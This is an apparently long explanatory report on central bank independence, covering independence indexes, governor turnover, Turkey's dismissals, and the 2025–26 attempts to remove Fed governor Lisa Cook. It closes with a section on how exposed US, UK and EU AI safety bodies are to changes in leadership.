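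| Who appoints | The bank's board 1; a council of the board, executive and legislature 0.75; the legislature 0.5; the executive collectively 0.25; one or two members of the executive 0 |
| Dismissal | No provision for it 1; only for reasons unrelated to policy 0.83; at the discretion of the bank's board 0.67, the legislature 0.5 or the executive 0.17; unconditionally by the legislature 0.33 or the executive 0 |
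| Holding another government office | Forbidden 1; only with the executive's permission 0.5; no rule against it 0 |

The average of these four makes up 20% of the overall score. Limits on lending to the government make up half, and the rest covers the bank's objectives and its role in making policy. In the 1980s, West Germany had the highest score, 0.69. The United States had 0.48, and the United Kingdom, whose government still set interest rates, had 0.27.

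Applied roughly to current rules, the four items give scores of about 0.71 for the ECB's president, 0.65 for the Bank of England's governor and 0.52 for the Fed's chair. The Fed scores lowest because its chair has a four-year term and the president makes the appointment. The items cover only the chief executive, so they leave out the long, staggered terms of the Fed's other governors and the role of the Reserve Bank presidents. They also don't lower the Bank of England's score for how quickly the government can replace the rest of its committee.

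The overall score also depends little on the rules that matter most for a change of leader, because each of the four items counts for only 5% of the total. If Congress had let presidents dismiss the Fed's chair at will in the 1980s, the American score would have fallen only from 0.48 to about 0.44. Tighter limits on lending could easily have offset that drop. The index summarizes a central bank's legal position reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to how much one dismissal could change. Romelli (2024) has since expanded the approach to 42 questions and kept the scoring close to the original.

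A long legal term does not ensure a long stay either. Cukierman and colleagues found that central banks whose heads had longer legal terms changed heads less often, but legal term length and the decade together explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover. Argentina's law gave its governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even just the finance minister changed, and the average stay was about one year.

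### The case for shorter terms and removal at will

Some critics think the Fed's protections are already too strong. In *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Katz and Miran (2024) blamed these protections for groupthink and for the Fed's slow response to the inflation of 2021. They noted that nobody at the Fed had lost a job over that inflation, although two officials had resigned over their personal trading, and that no governor had dissented from an interest-rate decision since 2005. They also repeated Conti-Brown's argument that 14-year terms make governors more political by encouraging them to time their resignations. Miran later served as a Fed governor, from September 2025 to May 2026.

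Their plan has several parts, which they say need to go together:

- Governors and Reserve Bank presidents would serve a single eight-year term, counted from the day they are confirmed.
- The US president could dismiss any of them at will.
- Governors could not work in the executive branch for four years after leaving.
- State governors would choose the Reserve Banks' directors, who would go on choosing the Reserve Bank presidents.
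- All 12 Reserve Bank presidents would vote at every FOMC meeting, which would change the balance from 7–5 in the governors' favour to 12–7 against them.

The shorter terms would make little difference by themselves. With seven seats and eight-year terms, a president would fill 3.5 seats (7 × 4/8) in four years, the same as presidents have filled since 1936. Letting the president remove governors at will would change much more. Katz and Miran expected a new president to nominate all seven governors early in the term, and relied on the Reserve Banks to balance this. If the parties split the 12 Reserve Banks evenly, the president's party would have 13 of the 19 votes. They considered this similar to the existing system, in which a president gradually fills most of the board.

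The plan's main weakness is that the president could also dismiss the Reserve Bank presidents. State governors' appointees would choose the replacements, but the Board of Governors, by then all nominated by the president, would have to approve them. A president determined to control interest rates could keep dismissing and rejecting people until the Reserve Banks sent someone acceptable. The threat of dismissal alone could influence votes. Katz and Miran accepted that markets might expect easier money and push up long-term interest rates. To limit this, they suggested introducing removal at will one seat at a time and announcing widely respected nominees together with the reform, but these steps would help only with the first set of appointments.

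They also argued that their plan would protect the FOMC if the Supreme Court struck down for-cause removal protection, which they thought might happen soon. A president could then take over the existing FOMC by replacing all seven governors, but under their plan those seven would be a minority. The worry was reasonable, and on the day of the Cook ruling the court did strike down such protection for the Federal Trade Commission. But it made an exception for the Fed, by five votes to four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). For now, this removes most of the reason to give up the protection voluntarily, though a one-vote majority is not a secure safeguard.

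Waller defended the Fed's existing structure in his 2025 speech, without mentioning Katz and Miran. He said that voters already hold the Fed to account through nominations and Senate confirmation, and that the structure had "stood the test of time". Appointment records partly support him, since presidents replace governors about twice as fast as the 14-year terms suggest. But much of this turnover happens because governors return to university posts or take other jobs. It lets new presidents appoint governors whether or not the old board performed well, so it doesn't really answer the complaint that nobody was held accountable for the mistakes of 2021.

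## Do legal protections keep central banks independent in practice?

In the 1980s Turkey's central bank had almost as much legal independence as the Fed, scoring 0.46 to the Fed's 0.48 on an index by Cukierman and colleagues. Yet Turkey changed its governor every two and a half years on average, and its inflation was about 50% a year (41% on the logarithmic scale they used), compared with 5% in the United States. Legal protections can fail because a government ignores them or finds another way to influence the bank. Economists have tried to measure how often they fail and how this affects inflation.

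### Laws in rich countries, turnover in poorer ones

Cukierman and colleagues compared countries' central bank laws and turnover of governors decade by decade from 1950 to 1989. They expected independence to decline seriously above a threshold of 0.2 to 0.25 changes of governor a year, because governors then typically stay for less than the four or five years between elections, so each government can choose its own. Over the four decades, none of the rich countries averaged more than 0.2 changes a year, while more than half of the developing countries did.

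The two groups' laws were similar in the 1980s, with median independence scores of 0.33 and 0.34. Among the rich countries, those whose central banks had more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. The estimates imply that inflation would be about 3 percentage points lower in a country with West Germany's law (0.69) than in one with Belgium's (0.17).

Among developing countries, legal independence had no detectable relationship with inflation, but turnover of governors had a strong one. On these estimates, a developing country that changed its governor every two years would have inflation of about 25% if a similar country that changed its governor once a decade had 10%. Even in developing countries with low turnover, legal independence did not help to predict inflation.

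Low turnover among governors can also be a misleading sign of independence. Iceland changed its governor once in 29 years, less often than any other rich country, yet had the highest inflation among them. Cukierman and colleagues thought that some of the very low turnover rates, including those of Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, were probably due to governors being fairly subservient.

### Does turnover cause inflation?

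Governors may lose their jobs because of high inflation, in which case turnover is partly a result of inflation. Cukierman and colleagues found that high turnover in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, and that high inflation also predicted more turnover. They described this as a vicious circle, in which inflation damages the bank's reputation and authority, and the weakened bank then allows more inflation.

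Dreher, de Haan and Sturm (2007), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?*, examined governors' terms in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. A governor was more likely to lose the post in a given year if much of the term had passed, the government or regime was unstable, there was an election, or inflation was high. After accounting for inflation's effect on turnover, they found no significant relationship between turnover and inflation, and concluded that turnover is a poor indicator of independence.

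Cukierman and colleagues had tried a similar correction and still found that turnover affected inflation. The method needs a variable that influences turnover but is otherwise unconnected to inflation. One of the variables they used, inflation in the previous decade, doesn't meet that condition, because their own estimates show that it strongly predicts later inflation even when turnover is the same. This makes the later, negative result easier to believe.

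Inflation's effect on governors' job security is less certain than the 2007 paper suggests. An early version of a related study, *When is a central bank governor fired?* (Dreher, de Haan and Sturm, 2006), listed high inflation among the causes of turnover. The published version, *When is a central bank governor replaced?* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2010), looked at governors who left before the end of their legal terms and does not list inflation. Both versions list elections and political instability. A governor's position therefore seems weakest when power is changing hands, which is when a fixed term is supposed to help most.

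Part of the problem is that the turnover rate counts retirements and dismissals alike. Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu separated them in a 2011 study. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, reports their finding that early removals and replacements by government allies raised inflation, but routine changes at the end of a term did not. Knowing why someone left and who took over is therefore much more informative than counting departures.

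### Choosing a loyal governor

A government that can't dismiss a governor can still wait for the post to fall vacant and fill it with someone loyal. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, looked for this in 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They applied three tests to each appointment:

- **Ties to the government.** An appointee failed if their last job was in the executive, if their known politics matched the ruling party's, or if they had relatives in the ruling party or coalition. About 44% had no such ties.
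- **Press coverage.** An appointee failed if the international press described the choice as politically motivated and a threat to the bank's independence. About 62% passed.
- **Expert opinion.** The researchers wrote to 587 academic economists with no central bank contract, and 262 replied. They considered 61% of the governors independent at the time of appointment.

The share of tests that an appointee passed gives an index from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.55.

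These tests are imperfect. Most of the ties are ideological, and a governor can agree with a government without taking orders from it. A governor with ties to one government may also be an obstacle to the next. Yannis Stournaras counts as having a tie because he had been Greece's finance minister before he became governor of its central bank in 2014. Greek prosecutors later charged his wife, whom a court acquitted after many years, and many people saw the case as an attempt to make him resign. The economists also gave their opinions in 2020, when they already knew how each governor had turned out. Even so, a governor who scored 0.37 higher on the index (one standard deviation, or roughly one extra test passed) was about 32% less likely to leave early.

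Legal independence rose sharply after 1997, but appointments did not become more independent. Ioannidou and colleagues also looked separately at the legal provisions on how governors are chosen, how long they serve and how they can be removed, and found no relationship with the independence of appointments. After a central bank gained control of monetary policy, the relationship became strongly negative, meaning that countries that gave governors more protection tended to choose more political ones.

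The researchers explain this with what Daron Acemoglu and colleagues call a seesaw effect. When a reform closes one route of influence, politicians still want the same things, so they use another. Once a bank sets interest rates and its governor is hard to remove, a government cares far more about who the governor is than it did when the finance minister could give the bank instructions.

The press test could exaggerate the change, because journalists are unlikely to accuse a government of undermining a bank's independence before the bank has any. But the biographical records, which don't have this problem, show the same pattern on their own. It is harder to tell which reform politicians were reacting to, because countries often introduced several at once, and control over the bank's own finances gives an even stronger result than control over monetary policy.

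Governors who scored one standard deviation higher on independence also had inflation about 0.46 percentage points lower. The chance of a government debt crisis during their tenure was about 4 percentage points lower, a large difference given the average chance of 5.5%. Their scores were not linked to banking or currency crises. As Ioannidou and colleagues acknowledge, a government that already has high inflation or heavy debts may be more inclined to appoint an ally, so these figures don't show that the governors caused the difference.

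To get better evidence on cause, they looked at how investors reacted in the 11 days around each announcement, leaving out cases where the previous governor had left early. Two-year government bonds returned 0.12% more when the appointee scored one standard deviation higher. The effect is small, but investors had only just learned who the governor would be. The currency also tended to rise, but not by a statistically significant amount.

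Bolhuis and colleagues examined 132 changes of governor in 28 economies from 2000 to 2024 and used news reports to judge the motives for each. They classed 50 as political, including about half of those in emerging markets and 13% of those in advanced economies. Countries with stronger central bank laws did not have fewer political changes. Governors who left in a political change had served 3.4 years on average, and the rest had served 6.1.

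After a political change was announced, short-term interest rates fell, economic growth sped up for a while, and inflation rose, though the inflation estimates are quite uncertain. Politicians therefore got some of what they wanted, but the effect on credibility depended on the new governor. Bolhuis and colleagues called governors "unorthodox" if they favoured unconventional tools or closer coordination with the government's budget policy. When a political change brought in an unorthodox governor, long-term inflation expectations rose within two years by about 1 percentage point more than in comparable countries. They did not rise when the new governor was orthodox, which was the case in 32 of the 50 political changes.

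This suggests a bank can survive a political appointment if the new head follows established practice. But the researchers judged orthodoxy using news from each governor's whole time in office. Governors whose policies had gone badly may have been more likely to be labeled unorthodox, which would exaggerate the contrast between orthodox and unorthodox governors.

### Turkey, 2019 to 2024

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has long maintained that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what most economists believe. A decree in July 2018 let him appoint the central bank's governor alone. Over the next six years Turkey had six governors:

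| Governor | Time in office | Interest rate on leaving | Inflation on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | April 2016 – July 2019 | 24% | 16% |
| Murat Uysal | July 2019 – November 2020 | 10.25% | 12% |
| Naci Ağbal | November 2020 – March 2021 | 19% | 16% |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | March 2021 – June 2023 | 8.5% | 40% |
| Hafize Gaye Erkan | June 2023 – February 2024 | 45% | 65% |
| Fatih Karahan | From February 2024 | – | – |

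Erdoğan dismissed Çetinkaya for refusing to cut rates. His successor, Uysal, cut them from 24% to 8.25% in less than a year, and the lira fell to record lows. Erdoğan then replaced Uysal with Ağbal, a former finance minister from his own party, who would have counted as having ties to the government under Ioannidou and colleagues' test. Ağbal still raised rates from 10.25% to 19% in four months. Erdoğan dismissed him two days after the last increase, and the lira lost as much as 15% when markets reopened.

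Kavcıoğlu, a former member of parliament for the ruling party, had criticised the increases in a newspaper column. From September 2021 he cut rates while inflation was rising. The bank's monetary policy committee gave little protection because Erdoğan could change its members too, and he dismissed three that October. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Energy prices pushed up inflation almost everywhere that year, but in the euro area it peaked at 10.6%.

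After winning the 2023 election, Erdoğan appointed Erkan, a former banker, as governor and let her raise rates. She resigned after a newspaper reported that her father had interfered in the bank's work, which the bank denied. Bolhuis and colleagues do not count her departure as political, partly because her deputy, Karahan, succeeded her. Karahan raised the rate to 50% in March 2024, but inflation climbed to 75% in May before beginning to fall.

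Turkey changed governors five times in the six years from 2019 to 2024, a turnover rate of 0.83 a year, which is about twice its average from 1950 to 1989. Ağbal's case also qualifies the finding that laws on tenure make little difference. Erdoğan had chosen someone close to him and still didn't get the policy he wanted, so he used his power to dismiss him. An effective rule against such dismissals would have kept Ağbal's 19% interest rate in place for longer, at least until Erdoğan found another way to lower it.

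### Pressure without a dismissal

Few governments sack governors as often as Turkey's did. To measure less visible interference, Binder (2024), in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, describes a dataset that records mentions of political pressure on central banks in regular country reports from two business research firms, the Economist Intelligence Unit and Business Monitor International. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* reports that about 10% of 118 central banks faced such pressure in an average year in the 2010s, including banks with strong legal independence. Bolhuis and colleagues note that in Binder's data, more pressure was associated with higher and more persistent inflation.

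The true share is probably above 10%, since analysts can report only the pressure they hear about. A bank that already does what its government wants will also appear to face no pressure.

Most political pressure seems to fall on the head of the bank, even when a committee makes the decisions. Ioannidou and colleagues cite Thomas Drechsel's finding that 92% of US presidents' meetings with Fed officials were with the chair. *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, a survey of recent research by Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), concludes that political pressure often leads central banks to change their policies, and that non-populist governments apply it too.

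In *Populism and central bank independence*, Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan followed about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018. When populist rhetoric in a country increased, its central bank's legal independence fell, by about 5 points out of 100 on one index and 12 on another. But populist governments were no more likely than others to remove governors early. The researchers suggest that a dismissal is visible and alarms investors, while a governor who gives in to threats doesn't need replacing. Ioannidou and colleagues found that populists appointed more politically connected governors, which fits this explanation.

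Such weakening of the law is still the exception. According to IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt, Romelli counted 35 cases after 2016 in which reforms made central banks more independent and only seven in which independence declined. But the law predicts little about appointments, so the 35 reforms may be less reassuring than they seem.

### Would inflation have been low anyway?

Some economists doubt that central bank independence causes low inflation. A country whose people strongly dislike inflation may elect governments that keep prices stable and may also choose to have an independent central bank. Low inflation and independence would then occur together even if independence had no effect. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that the opposition to inflation that matters comes from the financial sector, and that an independent bank keeps inflation low only where it has that sector's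 support.

*The Myth of Central Bank Independence*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, makes a similar case. Its main example is Japan, whose central bank had one of the lowest scores for legal independence until the 1990s but still kept prices stable. Cukierman and colleagues had also noticed this, and attributed it to the finance ministry, which had a lot of influence over the bank and an unusually strong dislike of inflation. That explanation supports the sceptics, because it means that prices were stable because of the preferences of those in power rather than the bank's independence.

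The Mercatus study adds that legal scores overstate the Fed's independence and understated the Bank of Japan's. Eijffinger and de Haan found striking differences between legal indexes for some central banks, although most of the indexes are based on the same one. Inaccurate scores make the statistical evidence on both sides less reliable, and they could easily make a real effect of the law look weak.

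The former socialist countries offer another test, because many wrote new central bank laws in the 1990s. Cukierman, Miller and Neyapti's *Central Bank Reform, Liberalization and Inflation in Transition Economies* covers 26 of these countries. On average, they gave their central banks more legal independence than rich countries had in the 1980s. This legal independence had no relationship with inflation in the early stages of economic liberalisation. Laws copied from abroad apparently had little effect while prices and institutions were still in upheaval.

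Defenders of independence have more data than they had in 1992. According to Crowdfund Insider's *ECB Official Argues For Central Bank Independence*, an economist at the European Central Bank studied 155 central banks over 50 years and concluded that independence helps keep prices stable. Eijffinger and de Haan report that most recent studies of changes in legal independence find that inflation falls when independence rises. Such studies compare a country with its own past, so a lasting national dislike of inflation, like West Germany's, cannot explain the result, though a sudden change of opinion could. Voters who have just lived through very high inflation might demand both a new law and a government willing to stop printing money.

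*How crucial is central bank independence?* (2025), from the research consultancy Capital Economics, argues that economists have often overstated the evidence that independence lowers inflation, but that sustained political intrusion would still be damaging. That seems about right. The studies of political appointments and the Turkish case both suggest that losing actual independence does harm, but there is much weaker evidence that a better statute prevents the loss.

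### Which protections hold

When Cukierman and colleagues examined the parts of central bank law separately, limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole relationship between law and inflation in rich countries. The rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal added nothing significant, and neither did the bank's stated objectives or its role in making policy. This doesn't prove that tenure rules are useless, because rich countries rarely dismissed governors even where the law allowed it. But a lending limit restricts a specific act, so auditors and investors can see whether the bank has lent too much. The limit also applies whether or not the governor is loyal to the government.

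An inflation target works in a similar way. Ioannidou and colleagues found that in countries with an explicit target, the governor's personal independence made no difference to inflation, and bond investors reacted less to who was appointed. Euro membership weakened the link between the governor's independence and inflation but did not remove it. Countries with targets may have governments that interfere less anyway. Still, this is some of the most useful evidence for anyone designing an oversight body, because it suggests that a published standard can make the choice of leader matter less, whereas a term of office only delays that choice.

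Rules about appointment have the worst record. They may require a vote or a qualified candidate, but a government can usually find someone who meets the formal conditions and shares its views. Protection from dismissal blocks the most direct form of interference when a government respects it, and Ağbal's short tenure shows what can happen without it. However, this protection also leads governments to put more effort into choosing the governor, and into threats or changes to the law if the governor disappoints them.

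Outside pressure led governments to choose more independent governors while their countries were trying to join the European Union or borrowing from the IMF, because the EU could refuse them membership and the IMF could withhold loans. That pressure ends when an IMF programme finishes or a country joins the EU, although EU law continues to protect the country's governor from dismissal.

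## How did the Federal Reserve hold up under presidential pressure in 2025 and 2026?

President Trump repeatedly demanded lower interest rates in 2025 and 2026, and his administration threatened two of the Fed's seven governors with legal action, accusing Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud and opening a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the chair. Both were still on the board when Powell's term as chair ended in May 2026. The rules on dismissal only partly explain why they kept their seats. A senator from Trump's own party also helped, as did Powell's decision to stay.

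### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

On 20 August 2025, William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter on social media accusing Cook of fraud. He said that in 2021, the year before she joined the board, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get cheaper loans. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" On 25 August he sent her a letter dismissing her for cause. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which recounts these events, notes that no president had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the Fed's 111-year history.

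Cook denied the accusation, and prosecutors had filed no charges by October 2026. *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook*, an analysis from the Brookings think tank, reports that Reuters found other documents describing one of the homes as a vacation home. According to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception*, Cook called the accusation a "manufactured pretext" for removing someone who would not set rates to please the president. If she is right, the norm against dismissing Fed officials over policy failed immediately.

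The statute worked better. Cook sued within three days, and on 9 September a district court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued. Six days later, an appeals court refused to suspend the order, the Congressional Research Service reports. The government then went to the Supreme Court, which left her in place until it ruled the following June.

The delay mattered because a replacement for Cook would have been Trump's fourth appointee on the seven-member board. He had already appointed Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, and Stephen Miran joined them in September 2025. Four votes would have been enough to block the reappointment of the Reserve Bank presidents when their terms ended in February 2026. Trump's appointees might not have done so, since Waller has publicly defended the Fed's structure. Cook was still in her seat that month, and the next such opportunity comes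 in 2031.

### The investigation of Jerome Powell

Trump had talked several times about removing Powell. In late 2025 the Justice Department began investigating whether Powell had made false statements to Congress about the renovation of a Fed building. His protection from dismissal was little help against the investigation, because prosecutors don't need cause under the Federal Reserve Act to investigate a governor.

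The courts and the Senate gave Powell more protection. A judge threw out subpoenas in the case (Rugaber, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026). Trump had nominated Kevin Warsh to succeed Powell as chair, but at least one Republican on the Senate Banking Committee would not vote to advance the nomination until the department dropped the investigation. The department did so in April 2026, reportedly for this reason, according to Brookings. The Fed's inspector general continued a separate investigation.

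The senator had this leverage because Powell's term as chair was about to end and Trump wanted his own nominee in the post. A year or two earlier, there would have been no nomination to hold up. Research on other countries suggests that central bank heads are most vulnerable when political power changes hands, but here the approaching vacancy helped protect Powell. That protection also depended on something no law can guarantee, a senator willing to defy a president of the same party.

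Warsh became chair in May 2026. Chairs usually leave the board when they step down, but Powell stayed on as a governor, a position whose term runs until January 2028. Warsh therefore took the seat that Miran had held, and Trump still had three appointees on the board. If Powell had left, Trump could have filled a fourth seat.

Whatever Powell's reasons for staying, this protection depended on one person's choice. If he stayed to deny Trump a vacancy, his decision was also an example of the political timing that critics of 14-year terms complain about.

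### What the Supreme Court decided

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cook by five votes to four, leaving the district court's order in place while the case continued. It did not decide whether Trump could ultimately dismiss her. The ruling depended on whether the government was likely to win. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected three of the government's arguments and said that accepting any of them would in effect turn removal for cause into removal at will.

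The government argued that no court could review a president's finding of cause. Roberts agreed that only the president can decide to remove a governor (apart from impeachment by Congress), but held that judges must decide what the statute means by "cause". Congress could have allowed dismissal at will or ruled out court review, but it had done neither.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as cause. The government's definition included any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, but not disagreement over policy. Cook's covered only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the job, which would have excluded anything she did before her appointment. The court rejected both definitions and called for a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. It said judges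 should ask whether the misconduct shows that someone is unfit for the post, or whether the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement. Roberts reasoned that if any past misstep were enough for removal, governors would have this in mind when they voted.

Cook's victory was partial, because the Supreme Court did not accept the district court's holding that only conduct in office could be cause for removal.

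The government's third argument was that a dismissed governor has to leave at once, even if a court later finds the dismissal illegal and awards back pay. The court held that judges can keep a governor in office during the case if she meets the usual conditions for such an order, including that she is likely to win. Without this power, a president could keep a governor out of office for a long time with no good reason, because lawsuits are slow.

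The court ruled on the narrower ground that Trump had given Cook no proper notice or hearing. The Federal Reserve Act doesn't mention either, but the Supreme Court had said in 1901 that both are essential before removing an officer with a fixed term. Roberts held that Congress wrote the Act with this rule in mind. Cook should have received at least an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The whole process could be in writing.

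According to a footnote, the rule doesn't apply to officers whom the president can remove at will. For them, a term of years is "a ceiling" on their time in office, "not a floor". A long term therefore gives an agency head no security unless the law also limits dismissal.

### The dissents

Justice Clarence Thomas disagreed with nearly all of this. He thought "for cause" requires only that the president have a cause, and that the alleged fraud was enough. He considered the 1901 statement about hearings a passing remark and thought the courts had no power to keep Cook in office. He would either have left the constitutional question undecided or struck down the governors' protection, as the court did for the Federal Trade Commission the same day.

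The other dissenters objected mainly to how much the court had decided. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, criticised it for settling "complicated and novel legal questions" before the lower courts had established the facts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the Fed's constitutional status was outside the scope of the case. She also saw "serious tension" between protecting the Fed and the ruling on the Federal Trade Commission.

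Only one of the four said that the governors' protection might be unconstitutional, so the protection is probably stronger than the vote suggests. Brookings considers the five-justice majority solid for the foreseeable future. Barrett's complaint still has some force, because the government had not challenged the protection and so neither side had argued the question in full. Roberts relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 and 1816 and kept largely free of presidential control. Brookings calls this history superficial and suspects that the majority mostly wanted to avoid the economic damage of putting monetary policy under the president. A later court may find such reasoning easier to set aside.

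### The committee of inquiry

Trump said after the ruling that he had lost only on procedure, and he promised to act immediately. CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* reported that the White House later told Cook he was considering firing her. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that on 9 October 2026 Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" and wrote that Cook "shall" answer its questions at a White House hearing on 5 November. President Taft had used a committee of the same name to consider dismissing two officials, and Roberts had cited it as an example of a more formal process than the law requires.

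The committee's three members all owed their positions to Trump: Kevin Hassett, his top economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, his choice to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his pick for labor secretary. Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, called the committee "demonstrably biased" and said Cook would be at meetings in Europe on the day of the hearing. The administration replied on 3 November that the committee might draw "adverse inferences" if she did not take part. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported that she declined anyway.

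By then the White House had moved the hearing to 14 December. Lowell said Cook would consider attending if the White House changed the membership and gave her time to study the evidence and prepare a response, according to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026).

Refusing to attend the hearing is risky for Cook. She won in June because the government had given her no real chance to respond, and it can now say that it offered her one. If Trump dismisses her again, she will have to show either that the hearing was unfair or that the accusation does not amount to cause. A court may then have to examine the facts before deciding whether she can stay in office during the case.

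The Supreme Court did not say that whoever holds a hearing must be neutral, and it accepted that a hearing might not change the president's mind. So far, the hearing requirement has mainly caused delay, with more than 15 months between the first dismissal letter and the December hearing date. Court review after a dismissal could be a stronger protection, because judges can ask whether the president's stated reason is the real one. A hearing committee made up of the president's own appointees might count as evidence that it isn't. But no court has yet applied the Supreme Court's standard to the facts of a dismissal.

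### How investors reacted

Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, economists at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, studied how markets moved around Trump's social media posts and selected press reports about the Fed after he returned to office in 2025. According to Nagel's April 2026 speech, they found that yields on US government bonds fell when the pressure rose, which suggests that investors expected lower interest rates. But share prices also fell, gold rose and the dollar weakened particularly strongly.

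Expectations of lower rates normally lift share prices, as they did after Trump's posts about the Fed in his first term. Frankovic and Karau concluded that in 2025 investors were worried about American institutions more broadly and moving money out of US assets. Measures of expected inflation did not rise and may have fallen slightly.

Nagel gave the direction of these movements but not their size. Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026), in *Jawboning the Fed*, estimated the effect on interest-rate expectations over a much longer period. They used AI language models to find public statements by US officials and members of Congress about the Fed in Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025, and to sort them by whether the speaker wanted lower or higher rates. They then looked at futures contracts, whose prices show what investors expect the Fed's interest rate to be. Each call for lower rates reduced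 the expected rate by the following amounts, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point):

| Month the contract covers | All years | Excluding Trump's presidencies |
|---|---|---|
| Current month | 0.91 | 1.58 |
| One month ahead | 0.62 | 1.37 |
| Two months ahead | 0.57 | 1.37 |
| Three months ahead | 0.50 | 1.24 |

A fall of 0.91 basis points means investors saw the chance of a quarter-point cut as nearly 4 percentage points higher. A single statement has a small effect, but a long campaign could have a larger one. Investors may stop reacting to demands they hear almost every day, which could be why the effect was weaker under Trump. Neither expected inflation nor expectations for rates further in the future changed measurably.

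Politicians tend to ask for lower rates when the economy is weakening, which is when investors would expect cuts anyway. To check for this, Baretti and colleagues compared periods when appointees of the president's party held a majority on the Fed's board with periods when they did not. The effect was about 1.5 basis points larger when they had a majority. A weak economy alone would not explain this difference, so investors seem to think it matters who appointed the governors. Replacing Cook would have given Trump such a majority.

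Investors may have stayed calm about inflation because they trusted the Fed to resist. Earlier presidents had more success in pressuring it. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel used records of personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, and relied on the case of Nixon and Burns to identify the effect of pressure. He found that pressure for lower rates raised prices strongly and persistently. If investors became less confident that the Fed would resist, their expectations of inflation might rise too.

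### Warsh and the next vacancy

It is too early to say whether Warsh will follow the wishes of the president who appointed him. The FOMC meets eight times a year, so he had chaired only about four meetings by early December 2026. A vote to cut rates would be weak evidence that he was deferring to the president, since he might favour lower rates for his own reasons. A better test would be a decision where the president wants a cut and the economic data clearly point the other way. Naci Ağbal faced that situation in Turkey and raised rates.

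Warsh has said little about Cook's case. When a reporter asked on 28 October whether he or the Fed would be involved in the hearing, he answered "not to my knowledge", according to ABC News. His answer distanced the Fed from the committee but did not defend Cook. The White House restarted its effort against Cook after its own nominee became chair, which suggests it did not think controlling the chair was enough.

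The Supreme Court's ruling also leaves other forms of pressure available. The head of another agency can still publish an accusation against a governor, and prosecutors can still open an investigation. Both impose legal costs and months of bad publicity, even if no wrongdoing is proven. Cook and Powell stayed on, but other governors might resign or avoid votes that would make them targets.

Even if Cook wins, Trump may get his fourth appointee, which would give his appointees control of the board, though not of the FOMC. Powell's term as governor ends in January 2028, a year before Trump's presidency does, although Powell can stay until the Senate confirms a successor. The court orders and Powell's decision to stay could therefore delay a Trump-appointed majority on the board by a little over two years, but they can't rule it out.

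## How exposed are government AI safety bodies to a change of leader?

Lisa Cook could fight her dismissal because a statute protects Fed governors. The heads of the main government AI safety bodies, CAISI in the United States, AISI in Britain and the AI Office in the European Union, have no such protection. No statute establishes CAISI or AISI. The AI Office enforces a detailed law, but that law gives the office's head no fixed term or job security. A new leader could therefore change a great deal at CAISI or AISI, but less at the AI Office, because the law sets out much of its work.

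### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the following month the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute's task, according to NIST (2024), was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines for advanced AI. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute carried on because the commerce secretary could keep it open without the order, but the secretary could also change it without anyone's permission.

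The secretary also chooses the director. Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Elizabeth Kelly as the first director on 7 February 2024 (Akin Gump, *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Under Kelly, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. She left on 5 February 2025 (Insurance Journal, *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role*, 2025), about two weeks after Trump took office.

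American officials often leave when the presidency changes hands, so we can infer little from Kelly's departure alone. But NIST also had no permanent director at that point. The Senate must confirm the director, and Axios (2025) reported that Trump had not yet nominated anyone. Staff also expected cuts. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, told Fortune (2025) that the cuts would severely reduce the government's ability to study AI risks and save very little money.

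In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His announcement, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. It also gave the centre a new mandate:

- The centre would be the AI industry's main point of contact in the government.
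- Its evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.
- It would assess foreign AI systems and look for hidden backdoors in them.
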